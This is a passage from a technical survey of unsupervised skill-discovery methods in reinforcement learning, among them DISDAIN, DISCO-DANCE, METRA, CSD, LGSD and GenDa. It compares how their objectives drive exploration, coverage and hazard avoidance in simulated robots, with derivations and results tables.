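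Gregor and colleagues described this problem in 2016. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, call it pessimistic exploration and trace it to two kinds of uncertainty that the reward doesn't distinguish. The discriminator's predictions can be uncertain because two skills visit the same state, in which case the policy should change, or because the discriminator has had too little training data, in which case the agent should visit the state more often.

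Their method, DISDAIN, separates the two by training several discriminators and adding a bonus where they disagree:

bonus = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

With two discriminators and two skills, the bonus is 0 in a state where both discriminators have learned to predict 50–50 because the skills visit it equally often. In a new state, one discriminator may predict 90–10 and the other 10–90. Their average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of 0.693, while each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.325. The bonus is the difference, 0.368. It disappears as the agent gathers data and the predictions converge.

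Strouse and colleagues tested this in a grid world with four rooms, where the agent could reach 103 cells within an episode and had 128 skills available. Without a bonus, the agent never learned more than 30 distinguishable skills and barely left the first room. DISDAIN and a simple bonus for rarely visited cells each roughly tripled the number learned, so the grid world alone doesn't show that disagreement is the better signal. On 57 Atari games, DISDAIN also increased the number of skills, but the novelty bonus RND did not help at any weight. The researchers suspect that RND suits a fixed task reward better than a skill reward that keeps changing as the discriminator learns.

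This grid world has more skills than reachable cells, so the agent must spread out to get near the maximum score. A robot with 16 skills and many joints can get near the maximum without spreading out, and DISDAIN helps less there. It removes the penalty on new states, but once the discriminators agree, two skills 1 cm apart again score as well as two skills 10 m apart.

A bonus that shrinks with use has another weakness, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance*. If some skills get to a new area first, they use up the bonus there, and a skill that is stuck elsewhere never benefits. Bonuses for rare states also push a skill away from familiar ground without giving it a direction. Their method, DISCO-DANCE, supplies a direction by having one skill lead others:

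1. Run every skill to its end point and continue from there with random walks.
2. Find the random walk that ended in the emptiest area, and make the skill it started from the guide.
3. Select as apprentices the skills that the discriminator can't yet recognise reliably. If it already recognises most of them, add new skills as apprentices.
4. Penalise each apprentice for choosing actions that differ from the guide's. The penalty weakens as the apprentice becomes recognisable and then ends, so the apprentice can settle somewhere of its own.

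Kim and colleagues compared coverage in three Ant mazes, counting how many of 100 floor cells the skills reached. Each figure is the average of ten runs.

| Method | Empty maze | U-shaped maze | Π-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 72.7 | 46.8 | 22.5 |
| DISDAIN | 70.1 | 45.8 | 22.9 |
| State marginal matching | 99.5 | 58.9 | 25.4 |
| DISCO-DANCE | 98.9 | 68.3 | 39.0 |

In the empty maze, a bonus for rarely visited states was enough. Guidance helped most where walls blocked the way. DISDAIN did no better than plain DIAYN, but it may have needed longer training. Kim and colleagues note that DISDAIN's original grid-world experiments took billions of steps, while their own tests on the DeepMind suite took two million.

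Even with guidance, the skills missed 61 of the 100 cells in the Π-shaped maze. Replacing DIAYN's reward with a distance-based one called LSD gave a coverage of 38.8 without a guide, almost the same as DISCO-DANCE. Combining LSD with guidance gave 45.8. So the choice of basic reward mattered about as much as the added guidance.

DISCO-DANCE is also the repair that requires the most care when the environment contains hazards. It selects the skill closest to unexplored territory and trains other skills to follow it. It treats areas the agent has avoided so far the same as areas the agent has not found.

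### Adding a reward for coverage

Another group of fixes changes the objective to directly reward visiting more states. In Le Tolguenec and colleagues' example, the two sets of skills have the same mutual information, but the state entropy H(S) is ln 8 for one and ln 4 for the other. Rewarding H(S) on its own would favour the set that covers more states.

CIC comes close to doing this. Its reward is a nearest-neighbour estimate of entropy, like APT's, applied to the features from the matching task. Laskin and colleagues also tried adding a term for how recognisable the skill is. After fine-tuning, the version with only entropy scored 0.78 on average, where 1 is expert performance, against 0.62 with the discriminator's output added. A version that rewarded the discriminator's uncertainty scored 0.77, too close to 0.78 to distinguish with three runs per task. The skill still matters because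 it shapes the features, and the policy collapsed when they removed the matching task.

On the Unsupervised RL Benchmark, CIC scored 79% higher than the next best skill-discovery method and 18% higher than the next best method of any kind. But a high score there doesn't mean that the skills take the agent far. Laskin and colleagues describe most of the skills as rather chaotic, although they could identify some for balancing, walking and flipping. Pure novelty methods behave similarly, as expected from their similar reward. ComSD, a later method, rewards both entropy and recognisable skills, and adjusts the balance between them.

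Le Tolguenec and colleagues' own method, LEADS, chooses specific places for each skill to go. It relies on the successor state measure, which describes how much time a skill will spend in state s₂ after starting from s₁, with later visits counting for less:

m(s₁, s₂, z) = Σ γᵗ p(sₜ = s₂ | s₀ = s₁, z),

where γ is a number slightly below 1. For each skill, LEADS looks for a target state that the skill is likely to reach but that the other skills are unlikely to reach and earlier policies rarely visited. It then trains the skill to spend more time there and the others to spend less. The researchers give up something for this, because the new objective is no longer a lower bound on mutual information. They report better exploration than earlier methods in mazes and robot control tasks.

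Xiao and colleagues start from the share of time that each skill spends in each state, written d_z(s). Their method, SD3, maximises the average of

ln [λ d_z(s) / (λ d_z(s) p(z) + Σ d_z′(s) p(z′))],

where the sum runs over all the other skills. If λ is 1, the denominator is the overall density p(s), and the objective is exactly I(S; Z). The researchers acknowledge that it reaches its maximum even if each skill sits in one state that no other skill visits. They therefore set λ above 1, which weakens the pressure on skills to avoid each other's territory, and add a reward for states that are new to the current skill. Skills then go through repeated rounds of spreading out, overlapping and separating again.

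Changing λ alone cannot fix the saturation. If the skills don't overlap at all, λ cancels out of the formula and the score is ln N, however small the region each skill covers. The regions grow because of the added novelty reward. In CIC and LEADS, too, they grow because the method favors new or rarely visited states, not because of mutual information. These methods therefore share a problem with novelty rewards, which is that a robot can find new joint angles and speeds without going anywhere.

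### Choosing what the discriminator sees

The oldest way to steer the skills is to hide most of the state from the discriminator. The designer chooses a function f(s), such as the robot's x and y coordinates, and the reward becomes

r = ln q(z | f(s)) − ln p(z).

If the discriminator sees only the agent's position, a raised leg no longer makes a skill recognisable, so the skills have to differ in position. The policy still receives the full state, which it needs to walk. Eysenbach and colleagues tried this on an Ant that had to visit several waypoints in order. They gave the discriminator only the position of the Ant's centre of mass, and a higher-level controller did better with the resulting skills than with ordinary DIAYN skills.

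Later papers use the same device routinely, so it is easy to overlook. Sharma and colleagues used it for both DADS and DIAYN in their Ant comparisons, and say that DIAYN needed it to learn competitive navigation skills. Even then, the same DIAYN skill ended up in widely different places from one run to the next, and a higher-level controller could not combine DIAYN skills to reach a goal, though it could combine DADS skills. In the Ant mazes above, Kim and colleagues gave x and y to the discriminator for every method. DIAYN therefore had this help when it covered 22.5 cells, and the result is little evidence of how an agent would do without it.

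This approach requires the designer to know before training that location is what matters, and to have a way to measure it. Measuring location takes one line of code with a state-based Ant, but with camera images it requires the same image-to-position function that a target distribution does.

Showing the discriminator only some features also removes the reward for variety in the others. If it sees only x and y, an Ant that walks to a spot and one that rolls there receive the same reward. For tasks such as running, jumping and flipping in the DeepMind suite, Kim and colleagues therefore showed the discriminator all the observations. How much generality to trade for control depends on how much the designer knows about the later tasks.

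The restriction prevents skills from being distinguishable without moving at all, but it does not remove the ceiling. Two skills that stop 1 cm apart still score the maximum of 0.693 nats if the discriminator can measure position that finely.

### Falls and traps

Some of these objectives discourage particular kinds of harm without any instruction to avoid them. DADS rewards predictable transitions, and a robot that flips lands unpredictably, so flipping tends to earn less reward. Sharma and colleagues observed that their Ant rarely flipped over and that their Humanoid, which falls easily, found stable gaits. They don't report how often falls occurred. Predictability is also a poor substitute for safety in general, because a robot can drive predictably into a hole.

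An agent trained with mutual information can also learn to avoid traps. Gregor and colleagues built a grid world in which a wrong action sends the agent to a corner, where it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. If many skills end up in that corner, the discriminator can't tell them apart, so their rewards are low. The agent learned to check its position before each move and crossed the dangerous area safely.

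This protection depends on the trap making different skills look the same. A robot lying in a pit may still be able to take up many recognisable poses, and a hazard circle with no physical effect doesn't change the robot. A designer could try to create the effect with a feature function f(s) that gives the same value for every hazardous state, so that skills sharing the hazard would be impossible to tell apart inside it and would receive less reward there. But if only one of 16 skills enters, the discriminator soon learns to identify it with certainty, and that skill receives the full reward of 2.77 for every step it stays in the hazard.

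## Choosing the distance that skills should cover

A mutual-information objective stops rewarding an agent for travelling further once its skills are distinguishable. Distance-maximising skill discovery removes this limit by rewarding the agent for skills that end far apart. The designer's choice of distance measure largely determines where the agent goes.

### From KL divergence to Wasserstein distance

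Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution p(s, z) and the product p(s) p(z). KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of outcomes, not on how far apart the outcomes are.

The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, put it in place of the KL divergence:

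I_W(S; Z) = W(p(s, z), p(s) p(z)).

They proposed this Wasserstein dependency measure for learning features of data such as images, and researchers on skill discovery later adopted it.

Suppose two equally likely skills take a robot to two spots a distance D apart. In p(s, z), half the probability is on "skill 1, spot 1" and half on "skill 2, spot 2". In p(s) p(z), each of the four combinations has a quarter. Turning the first distribution into the second requires moving a quarter of the probability from spot 1 to spot 2 and another quarter from spot 2 to spot 1. If only movement between states counts, the work is D/2. That is 0.5 cm for spots 1 cm apart and 5 m for spots 10 m apart, while the mutual information is 0.693 nats in both cases.

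*Wasserstein Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea directly by training policies to maximise the Wasserstein distance between the states that different policies visit. This required a way to train more than two policies at once and a way to divide one overall distance into rewards for single steps. METRA handles both with a simpler formula.

### Deriving METRA's reward

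Finding the cheapest way to move the earth is expensive when states have many dimensions. *Measures of Dependence based on Wasserstein distances* (2025) notes that applications often fall back on approximations for this reason. Park and colleagues start instead from a standard theorem, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which gives the same quantity as the solution to a different problem:

I_W(S; Z) = max over f of { E[f(s, z)] under p(s, z) − E[f(s, z)] under p(s) p(z) }.

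The function f scores how well a state and a skill match. It must be 1-Lipschitz, so its value never changes by more than the distance between its inputs. Without this limit, a network could raise the result by multiplying all its scores by a thousand, without changing the robot's behaviour. In the example with two spots, the best f gives D/2 to matching pairs and −D/2 to mismatched ones. The two averages are D/2 and 0, so the result is again D/2.

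An agent could already train on this form, but each reward would require scoring many randomly drawn skills for comparison. METRA avoids this by writing the score as an inner product,

f(s, z) = φ(s)·ψ(z),

where φ turns the state into a short list of numbers, ψ does the same for the skill, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With long enough lists, this form can approximate any continuous score. METRA then sets ψ(z) = z, which gives up some of that flexibility for simplicity. The latent space, into which φ maps states, therefore has as many dimensions as the skill vector.

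The next simplification is to look only at the last state of the episode, s_T. The objective becomes the average of φ(s_T)·z minus the product of the average φ(s_T) and the average z. If the skill prior has mean zero, the second part vanishes. Subtracting φ(s₀)·z changes nothing either, because the starting state doesn't depend on the skill. The result is the average of

(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z = Σ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ))·z.

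The right-hand side is a telescoping sum: every φ between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Since each term involves only one step, it can serve as the reward for that step:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

The zero mean matters because it removes the reward for movement that all skills share. Suppose two skills, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both move φ diagonally by 1 per step. Each earns a reward of 0.71 per step, although they do the same thing. If the skills are (1, −1) and (−1, 1) instead, the shared diagonal movement earns 0, and the skills have to move in different directions to earn anything.

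All this works for any distance. METRA uses temporal distance, the smallest number of environment steps needed to get from one state to another. The Lipschitz condition then says that φ(u) and φ(v) may be no further apart than the number of steps from u to v. Checking this for all pairs of states would require knowing every shortest route. Park and colleagues prove that it is enough to check single steps:

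‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for every possible transition.

If the shortest route from u to v takes 50 steps and φ changes by at most 1 per step, then φ(u) and φ(v) are at most 50 apart. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to compute temporal distances.

### Enforcing the limit

METRA enforces the limit with dual gradient descent, which works like a fine that adjusts itself. Training changes φ to increase the average over stored transitions of

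(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z + λ min(ε, 1 − ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖²).

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets the size of the penalty for breaking the limit. If φ moves by 1.2 on a typical step, then 1 − 1.2² is −0.44, so the second term is a penalty of 0.44λ. λ rises while this term is negative, until the penalty for breaking the limit outweighs the gain. If φ moves by only 0.5, the difference is 0.75, but the formula caps it at ε, which is 0.001. Staying far below the limit therefore earns almost no bonus, and λ slowly falls.

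Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run eight episodes, each with a randomly drawn skill, and store them.
2. Update φ using the formula above.
3. Raise or lower λ.
4. Update the policy with soft actor-critic on the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

The policy and φ increase the same quantity. The policy does this by making the robot travel, and φ does it by learning which differences between states it can enlarge most without breaking the limit. The penalty applies to an average over sampled transitions, so φ can still change by slightly more than 1 on some steps.

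### Returns in a 200-step episode

METRA's skill vectors for Ant have length 1, so the reward for each step is at most 1 if the limit on φ holds. Over 200 steps, a skill that moves φ by 1 in the direction of z at every step has a return of 200. A skill that stands still has a return near 0, and one that takes up a pose within 5 steps and holds it has a return of at most 5. A discriminator might recognise all three with certainty. METRA's reward is higher for the walk than for the pose, whereas DIAYN's could be higher for the pose if it were recognisable after 5 steps and the walk only after 50.

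A skill can reach 200 only if its last state really is 200 steps from its first by the shortest route. Running in a circle back to the start earns 0 in total, however fast the robot runs. (The training algorithm discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so the terms don't cancel exactly. With discounting, the steady walk is worth about 87.)

### Four ways to measure distance

*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) generalises the recipe to any distance d. The reward stays the same, and the constraint becomes ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x, y). The paper proves that d need not be a proper distance. If two states are far apart under d but a shorter chain of small steps connects them, the constraint limits ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ to the total length of the chain. The agent therefore looks for changes that it can't achieve through a series of easy ones.

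| Method | Distance between two states | What it favours | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | Straight-line distance between the lists of numbers that describe them | Large changes in any of the numbers | Objects the robot must first reach; camera images |
| CSD | How unlikely the transition is under the current skills | Changes the agent can't yet make easily | Irreversible changes; slow movements |
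| METRA | Number of environment steps | States that take long to reach | Irreversible changes; small, precise movements |
| LGSD | Difference between text descriptions | Changes that the prompt asks about | States that are hard to put into words |

LSD is the oldest of the four. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found it by taking apart a mutual-information objective. (Seohong Park is the first author of the papers on LSD, CSD and METRA.) For skills that are vectors, a common discriminator gives the score −½‖z − (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))‖², which equals

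(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z − ½‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖² + constant.

The first term rewards movement in the direction of z, and the second penalises moving far in the latent space. LSD drops the second term and instead limits the change in φ between two states to the Euclidean distance between them. It enforces this limit by rescaling the network's weights, without a Lagrange multiplier.

On the state-based Ant, LSD's skills travelled far in almost every direction, while DIAYN and DADS learned only poses unless the researchers restricted them to floor coordinates. This makes sense because a leg joint can turn only so far, but the Ant can keep moving across an open plane, so walking is the best way to make the Euclidean distance large.

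In a simulation of a robot arm at a table with a loose object, moving the gripper 10 cm changes the state as much as moving the object 10 cm, and is much easier. When Park and colleagues gave LSD the full state here, it learned to wave the gripper about but not to move the object. LSD had moved objects in its original tests, but there the researchers had set it to count only changes to the object.

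CSD addresses this by making easy changes count for less. It trains a model to predict the next state and measures how far the actual one deviates, in units of the usual deviation:

d(s, s′) = Σ ((s′ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²,

where μᵢ is the prediction for the i-th number in the state and σᵢ is its typical error. Suppose the gripper usually lands within 1 cm of the prediction and the object within 0.1 cm. A deviation of 1 cm then counts as 1 for the gripper and as 100 for the object. Once the agent has learned to push the object around, σ for the object grows and the distance shrinks, so the agent moves on to something harder.

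This happened in the Kitchen environment, where CSD received the state directly. After about 4,000 episodes, the distance was large for the sliding cabinet. Once the agent could open the cabinet, the distance fell and the agent went on to lift the kettle and open the microwave. With 16 skills, CSD completed about 10 of 13 tasks on average, compared with 2 for LSD, 4 for DIAYN and none for DADS. Neither rescaling the state for LSD nor training LSD with dual gradient descent produced similar results in the gripper simulation, so the learned distance seems to explain CSD's advantage.

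But accidents are also unlikely transitions. One of the 13 Kitchen tasks is called KettleFall, and CSD learned to flip as well as run on Ant and HalfCheetah. CSD will probably work against a designer who wants to keep a robot upright or its surroundings intact, at least until falls become routine.

METRA's temporal distance doesn't depend on how the state is written down, so it also applies to camera images. METRA favours whatever takes longest to change. An Ant can change its pose in a few steps, but crossing the floor takes many more. With two-dimensional skills, φ therefore learned to follow the Ant's x and y coordinates, although it was given no indication that position matters. Park and colleagues show that a simplified version of METRA is equivalent to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, with temporal distance as the measure.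 A small latent space captures the longest directions first, and with more skills the agent also learns shorter ones, such as poses and flips. Researchers disagree about whether METRA's success comes from temporal distance or from a form of mutual information hidden in its objective.

Temporal distance does not measure harm. A hazard circle with no physical effect takes no longer to cross than any other patch of floor, so an agent using METRA's skills will walk through it.

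### Measuring distance with words

Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, let the designer influence the distance through a written prompt. Their method, LGSD, computes the distance between two states in four steps:

1. A hand-written rule turns each state's numbers into a sentence.
2. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, rewrites the sentence into a description that follows the prompt.
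3. A second model turns each description into a vector.
4. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so identical descriptions have distance 0.

If the description doesn't change, φ can't change, and the movement earns no reward. For a robot arm, the prompt specified that the description give the distance between arm and object until the object had moved, and then how far it had moved. The arm therefore learned first to approach the object and then to push it. Averaged over 200 skills, LGSD moved the object 0.5 m, five times as far as the next best method. LSD, CSD and METRA could also move the object, but DIAYN and DADS could not. The comparison favours LGSD, though, because its prompt singles out the object, while the other methods had to treat all parts of the state alike.

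Rho and colleagues also used prompts to control where an agent goes. They trained four Ants, each with a prompt that allowed only the northern, southern, eastern or western half of the plane. In plots of 150 randomly drawn skills per prompt, the paths stayed largely within the intended half. With the robot arm, the object also went into the intended half but didn't reach all of it. They attribute this to the difficulty of pushing an object a long way, which requires changing the point of contact as the object moves.

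This is the most direct control over location among the four methods, and it takes only a change of prompt. But a prompt that gives every forbidden state the same description only removes the reward for moving around there. It adds no penalty for entering, so a skill can still cross the forbidden half to reach an allowed place, losing only time. Methods that learn the distance from human guidance develop the same idea further. LGSD also needs a rule for turning states into sentences, which is easy to write for coordinates and much harder for images.

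### One-way changes and straight lines

Distances in METRA's latent space are the same in both directions, but temporal distances often aren't. An agent may need 1 step to drop off a ledge and 100 to climb back. The constraint applies in both directions, so φ can place the top and bottom of the ledge at most 1 apart, as neighbours. Park and colleagues consider this acceptable in their environments, where most movements are easy to reverse. For other environments, they suggest replacing the Euclidean distance in the latent space with an asymmetric one. CSD has the same limitation.

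This helps the designer with some hazards. Suppose a robot falls into a small pit after 20 steps and can't get out. Everything in the pit is within a few steps of the edge, so φ can hardly move any further and the skill earns little more than 20, while a skill that walks around the pit can earn up to 200. As with the traps that an agent learned to avoid by maximising mutual information, the robot is protected only because the hazard stops it from moving. A forbidden room with a large floor would therefore attract skills.

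Because z stays fixed during an episode, a METRA skill earns the most reward by moving φ in a straight line. The path on the floor may still curve, because φ is not a linear function of the state. But the reward doesn't encourage skills to patrol a loop or to go somewhere and come back. It also discourages slow skills, because walking at half speed halves the return. Park and colleagues name this as a weakness of CSD. A robot that should slow down near people would have to learn that from another source.

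A higher-level controller can make up for some of this by changing z along the way. To reach a goal state g, it can point z from φ(s) towards φ(g) at each step, with no further training. This handles curved routes only if the controller has information about which areas to go around.

### Using known symmetries

METRA has to learn walking north and walking east separately, although for an Ant on an open plane they are the same movement in different directions. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) builds this symmetry into its method, GISD. When the state and the skill are both rotated, GISD's policy rotates its action to match. If one value of z makes the Ant walk north, rotating z by 90 degrees makes it walk east.

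This restriction provably does not lower the best achievable score if the environment is symmetric. Rotating the policy and the scoring function f of any best solution together gives another equally good solution, and averaging over all the rotations gives a symmetric solution with the same score. The proof requires the dynamics, the starting states, the skill prior and the distance all to be symmetric. Temporal distance meets this condition whenever the dynamics do.

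GISD replaces φ with a network whose output rotates with the state, and keeps METRA's reward and its limit of 1 per step. Chang and colleagues tested 90-degree rotations on the state-based Ant and left–right reflection on an image-based Quadruped. In both cases, GISD covered more floor than METRA with less experience. The evidence comes from four runs on Ant and five on Quadruped, and GISD was compared only with METRA. GISD also needs more computation, and the designer has to know the symmetry in advance.

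Hazards usually break the symmetry. Suppose a hole lies 10 m north of the start, with safe ground 10 m to the east, south and west. A strictly symmetric policy must treat all four places alike, so the agent either walks into the hole or avoids the three safe places too. The learning algorithm that Chang and colleagues used for Ant allows local departures from symmetry, which might reduce this problem, but they did not test it with hazards.

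### Learning from old experience

Making more network updates per environment step would seem an easy way to get more out of METRA's experience, but it doesn't work. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, found that it made METRA unstable, and they trace this to outdated skill labels. (The first author here is Jongchan Park, not Seohong Park.)

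METRA stores each episode together with the z that produced it and reuses both for a long time. Meanwhile, the policy and φ keep changing. Suppose that early in training z = (1, 0) happened to send the robot south, and that φ now represents south as (0, −1). The stored label tells the networks that this southward walk is an example of (1, 0), which is no longer true. The new method, GenDa, replaces the label with the direction in which the episode moved according to the current φ:

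z_new = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) / ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖.

The old walk then becomes a correct example of (0, −1). With relabelling, however, φ could map all episodes to the same direction and every label would fit perfectly, so GenDa adds a term that spreads the directions out.

A METRA skill learned from a fixed starting point may behave differently when the robot starts elsewhere, because the policy relies on the robot's absolute position. GenDa therefore also gives the policy a compressed version of the state that leaves out whatever φ already contains. Since φ mostly records position, the compressed state mainly describes the robot's posture.

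The researchers tested the skills by training a higher-level controller to reach goals with them. These are the success rates for the state-based Humanoid, averaged over four runs:

| Task | METRA | GenDa, 2 million steps | GenDa, 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual start, random goal | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Random start, random goal | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Easy maze | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
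| Hard maze | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

After 2 million steps of unsupervised training, GenDa already did better than METRA on average in every task, though results for the mazes varied a lot between runs. Its lead was largest when the starting point changed, as METRA's skills then almost never worked. On the state-based Quadruped with its usual start, METRA did as well as GenDa (0.81 against 0.78), so GenDa's advantage there is in transferring skills to new positions. GenDa also learned to move a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions, which METRA failed to do.

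GenDa keeps METRA's preference for large movements. Park and colleagues say this hinders the fine movements needed to handle objects and suggest letting the skill specify how large a movement should be.

Hiding the robot's position from the policy also makes it harder to keep the robot out of a fixed area. Without the position, a skill can't stop at a boundary unless it can sense the boundary some other way. The higher-level controller has to avoid the area instead, and if it chooses a new skill only every 25 or 50 steps, the robot may cross the boundary before the next choice.

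## Getting varied behaviour from camera images

Some methods learn to make a robot run when they receive its position and joint angles, but leave it almost motionless when they receive camera images instead. Others leave it motionless with either input, so the images are not always the cause. At least four different problems can prevent the robot from moving, and they need different remedies.

### Why skills learned from images stand still

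A robot observed through camera images can make its skills recognisable in many ways without travelling. A 64 × 64 colour image contains 12,288 values, but a discriminator needs very few of them. If a leg can take up 16 recognisable positions within a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, then 0.6% of the image is enough to identify 16 skills and maximise the mutual information. *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* (Meier and Mujika, 2022) describes the same problem for any observation with many dimensions, where an agent can encode a lot of information in a few dimensions and leave the rest of the state space unexplored. With an Ant's state, a designer can prevent this by showing the discriminator only x and y. This workaround is not available for ordinary camera images because no fixed group of pixels contains the robot's coordinates.

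LSD has a different problem. It rewards skills for large straight-line distances between states, but between two images this distance measures how much the colours change, which has little to do with how far the robot has moved. Suppose the camera follows a robot across a floor whose colour changes gradually. Walking 1 m changes 10,000 colour values by 0.01 each, which is a distance of √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. Lifting a leg changes 400 values by 0.5 each, which is a distance of √400 × 0.5 = 10. Lifting a leg therefore gets the same reward as walking 10 m, and a robot that can't walk yet will discover how to lift a leg much sooner.

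DADS has to predict the next state under each skill. That means predicting 29 numbers for the state-based Ant but 12,288 for a camera image, most of which describe the floor and background. Park and colleagues left DADS out of their image experiments because it required too much computation, so its absence from their results doesn't show that it would fail. Plan2Explore avoids this computation by predicting a compact summary of the image. A version of DADS could do the same, but its skills would then depend on what information the summary keeps.

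The image may also not show where the robot is. Suppose a robot walks across a plain grey floor with the camera following it. After each full stride, the image is the same as before. The function φ, which maps images into METRA's latent space, must give identical images the same value. METRA's rewards over a stride add up to the total change in φ, which is 0, so the robot could cross the whole floor and receive no total reward. Giving the network several successive images would reveal the robot's speed, but not its location. No change to the objective can fix this, because the agent never receives information about where the robot is.

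### The evidence from Quadruped and Humanoid

In the main comparison on images, from METRA's 2023 experiments, Park and colleagues trained METRA, DIAYN, CIC and LSD on the Quadruped and the Humanoid, using the same code base and 8 random seeds. The agents received only 64 × 64 camera images, and the researchers counted the 1 × 1 unit floor cells that the current skills covered. METRA learned to move in many directions with every seed, while DIAYN, CIC and LSD failed to discover locomotion on either robot.

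CIC failed even though it rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states and used the long skill vectors that suit it best. So adding a novelty reward is not enough to make a robot travel, probably because, as with joint angles, the robot can produce endless new images by moving its limbs without travelling.

Luan and colleagues repeated part of the comparison in 2026 with five seeds and again found DIAYN almost motionless. In their hazard tests, its scores on both image-based robots correspond to about four floor cells, as one would expect from a robot swaying where four cells meet. The scores subtract hazardous cells from safe ones, so a robot that moved widely could also score low, but this is unlikely because the scores varied by less than one cell between runs. DIAYN's scores on the state-based Ant also correspond to about four cells. LSD covered hundreds of cells on the Ant, but its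 scores on the two image-based robots were close to zero.

The two sets of experiments together give this picture:

| Method | State-based Ant | Image-based Quadruped and Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | Almost motionless | Almost motionless |
| CIC | Limited coverage | No locomotion |
| LSD | Travels far | Little or no locomotion |
| METRA | Travels far | Moves in many directions |

Agents trained with DIAYN stand still whether they observe camera images or joint sensor readings, so the cause is DIAYN's objective. LSD's objective works well with coordinates but fails with pixels, so its distance measure is the more likely cause of the failure.

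SMERL and DGPO, two methods that combine a task reward with a diversity reward based on mutual information, also did badly on images. In *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim and colleagues tested them with four seeds, using a task reward from a network they had trained on example videos. When the videos showed running, both methods learned only to stand upright at the starting point, barely moving. When the researchers declared the left side of the floor hazardous, their agents stood still in the safe area. In the Kitchen, the two methods learned two or three of the six tasks. METRA, which received no task reward, did cover ground on the Quadruped.

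Kim and colleagues tentatively suggest that mutual information is the cause. Their experiment can't confirm this, because SMERL and DGPO differ from METRA in more than the objective. The Quadruped is also hard to control in general. A METRA variant with a hand-written running reward as its distance struggled on it too, although that variant doesn't use mutual information.

Coverage is a better measure than task reward of whether an agent is staying still. In one of Park and colleagues' Humanoid tasks, the goal lies somewhere in a 10 × 10 square and counts as reached when the robot is within a distance of 3. A robot that starts at the centre of the square and never moves is within that distance of about 28% of the goals.

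### Is mutual information to blame?

Park and colleagues blame mutual information itself, because it doesn't account for distance. But their comparison can't isolate this cause, since METRA differs from DIAYN in several ways. METRA scores the change between two successive states instead of a single state, uses an inner product instead of a discriminator's probability, and limits how fast φ can change.

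*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) argues that mutual information can largely explain METRA's success. MISL stands for mutual information skill learning. The paper examines separately how METRA trains φ and how it trains the policy.

For φ, they start from a lower bound on the mutual information between a transition and the skill. Writing Δφ for φ(s′) − φ(s), the bound is

I(S, S′; Z) ≥ E[Δφ·z] − E[ln E′[exp(Δφ·z′)]],

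where z is the skill that produced the transition and E′ is the average over randomly drawn skills z′. The first term is large when φ moves in the direction of the running skill. The second term subtracts the score that the same transition would get with random skills. Researchers call this a contrastive bound, because it contrasts matching pairs of transitions and skills with random ones.

METRA's loss for φ has the same first term, but it then penalises the squared length of Δφ. Zheng and colleagues show that for short steps the two penalties are nearly the same:

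ln E′[exp(Δφ·z′)] ≈ ‖Δφ‖² / (2d),

where d is the number of dimensions of the skill vector. With two-dimensional skills and a step of length 1, the exact value is 0.236 and the approximation gives 0.25. On an Ant trained with METRA, the researchers measured a slope of 0.231 where the formula predicts 0.25. The two losses match only if METRA's multiplier λ has the value 1/(2d), though, and METRA adjusts λ during training. The result is therefore a close resemblance and not an identity.

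METRA enforces its limit on φ only on average. Zheng and colleagues also prove that the average of ‖Δφ‖² is exactly 1 for the best possible φ. They measured 0.988 after 20 million steps, with values for single steps spread around it. The distance between two states in the latent space can therefore be larger than the number of steps between them, so these distances are only an approximate guide to which states are close to a hazard.

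The policy is where METRA departs from mutual information. Its reward is Δφ·z, which is only the first term of the bound. A conventional mutual-information method would reward the policy for the second term as well. Zheng and colleagues call the second term an anti-exploration term. Its effect is easy to calculate for two-dimensional skills of length 1, if φ moves exactly in the direction of z:

| Length of Δφ | Reward without the second term | Reward with the second term |
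|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.58 |

Going from a step of 2 to a step of 4 adds 2 to METRA's reward, but only 0.40 to the full bound. Once φ's movement clearly identifies the skill, moving further adds little, just as with DIAYN's discriminator. LSD had already dropped a similar penalty on long movements from its own objective. Zheng and colleagues also give the shortened reward an interpretation in terms of information. It is approximately a lower bound on

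I(S, S′; Z) − I(S, S′; Δφ),

so the policy makes transitions informative about the skill while keeping down the total information that Δφ carries about the transition. This kind of trade-off is known as an information bottleneck.

They tested these ideas by changing one component at a time and measuring how much floor the state-based Ant covered, with ten seeds:

- They replaced METRA's loss for φ with the contrastive bound. The coverage stayed the same.
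- They restored the anti-exploration term in the policy's reward, in their own method CSF. The agent failed to discover skills.
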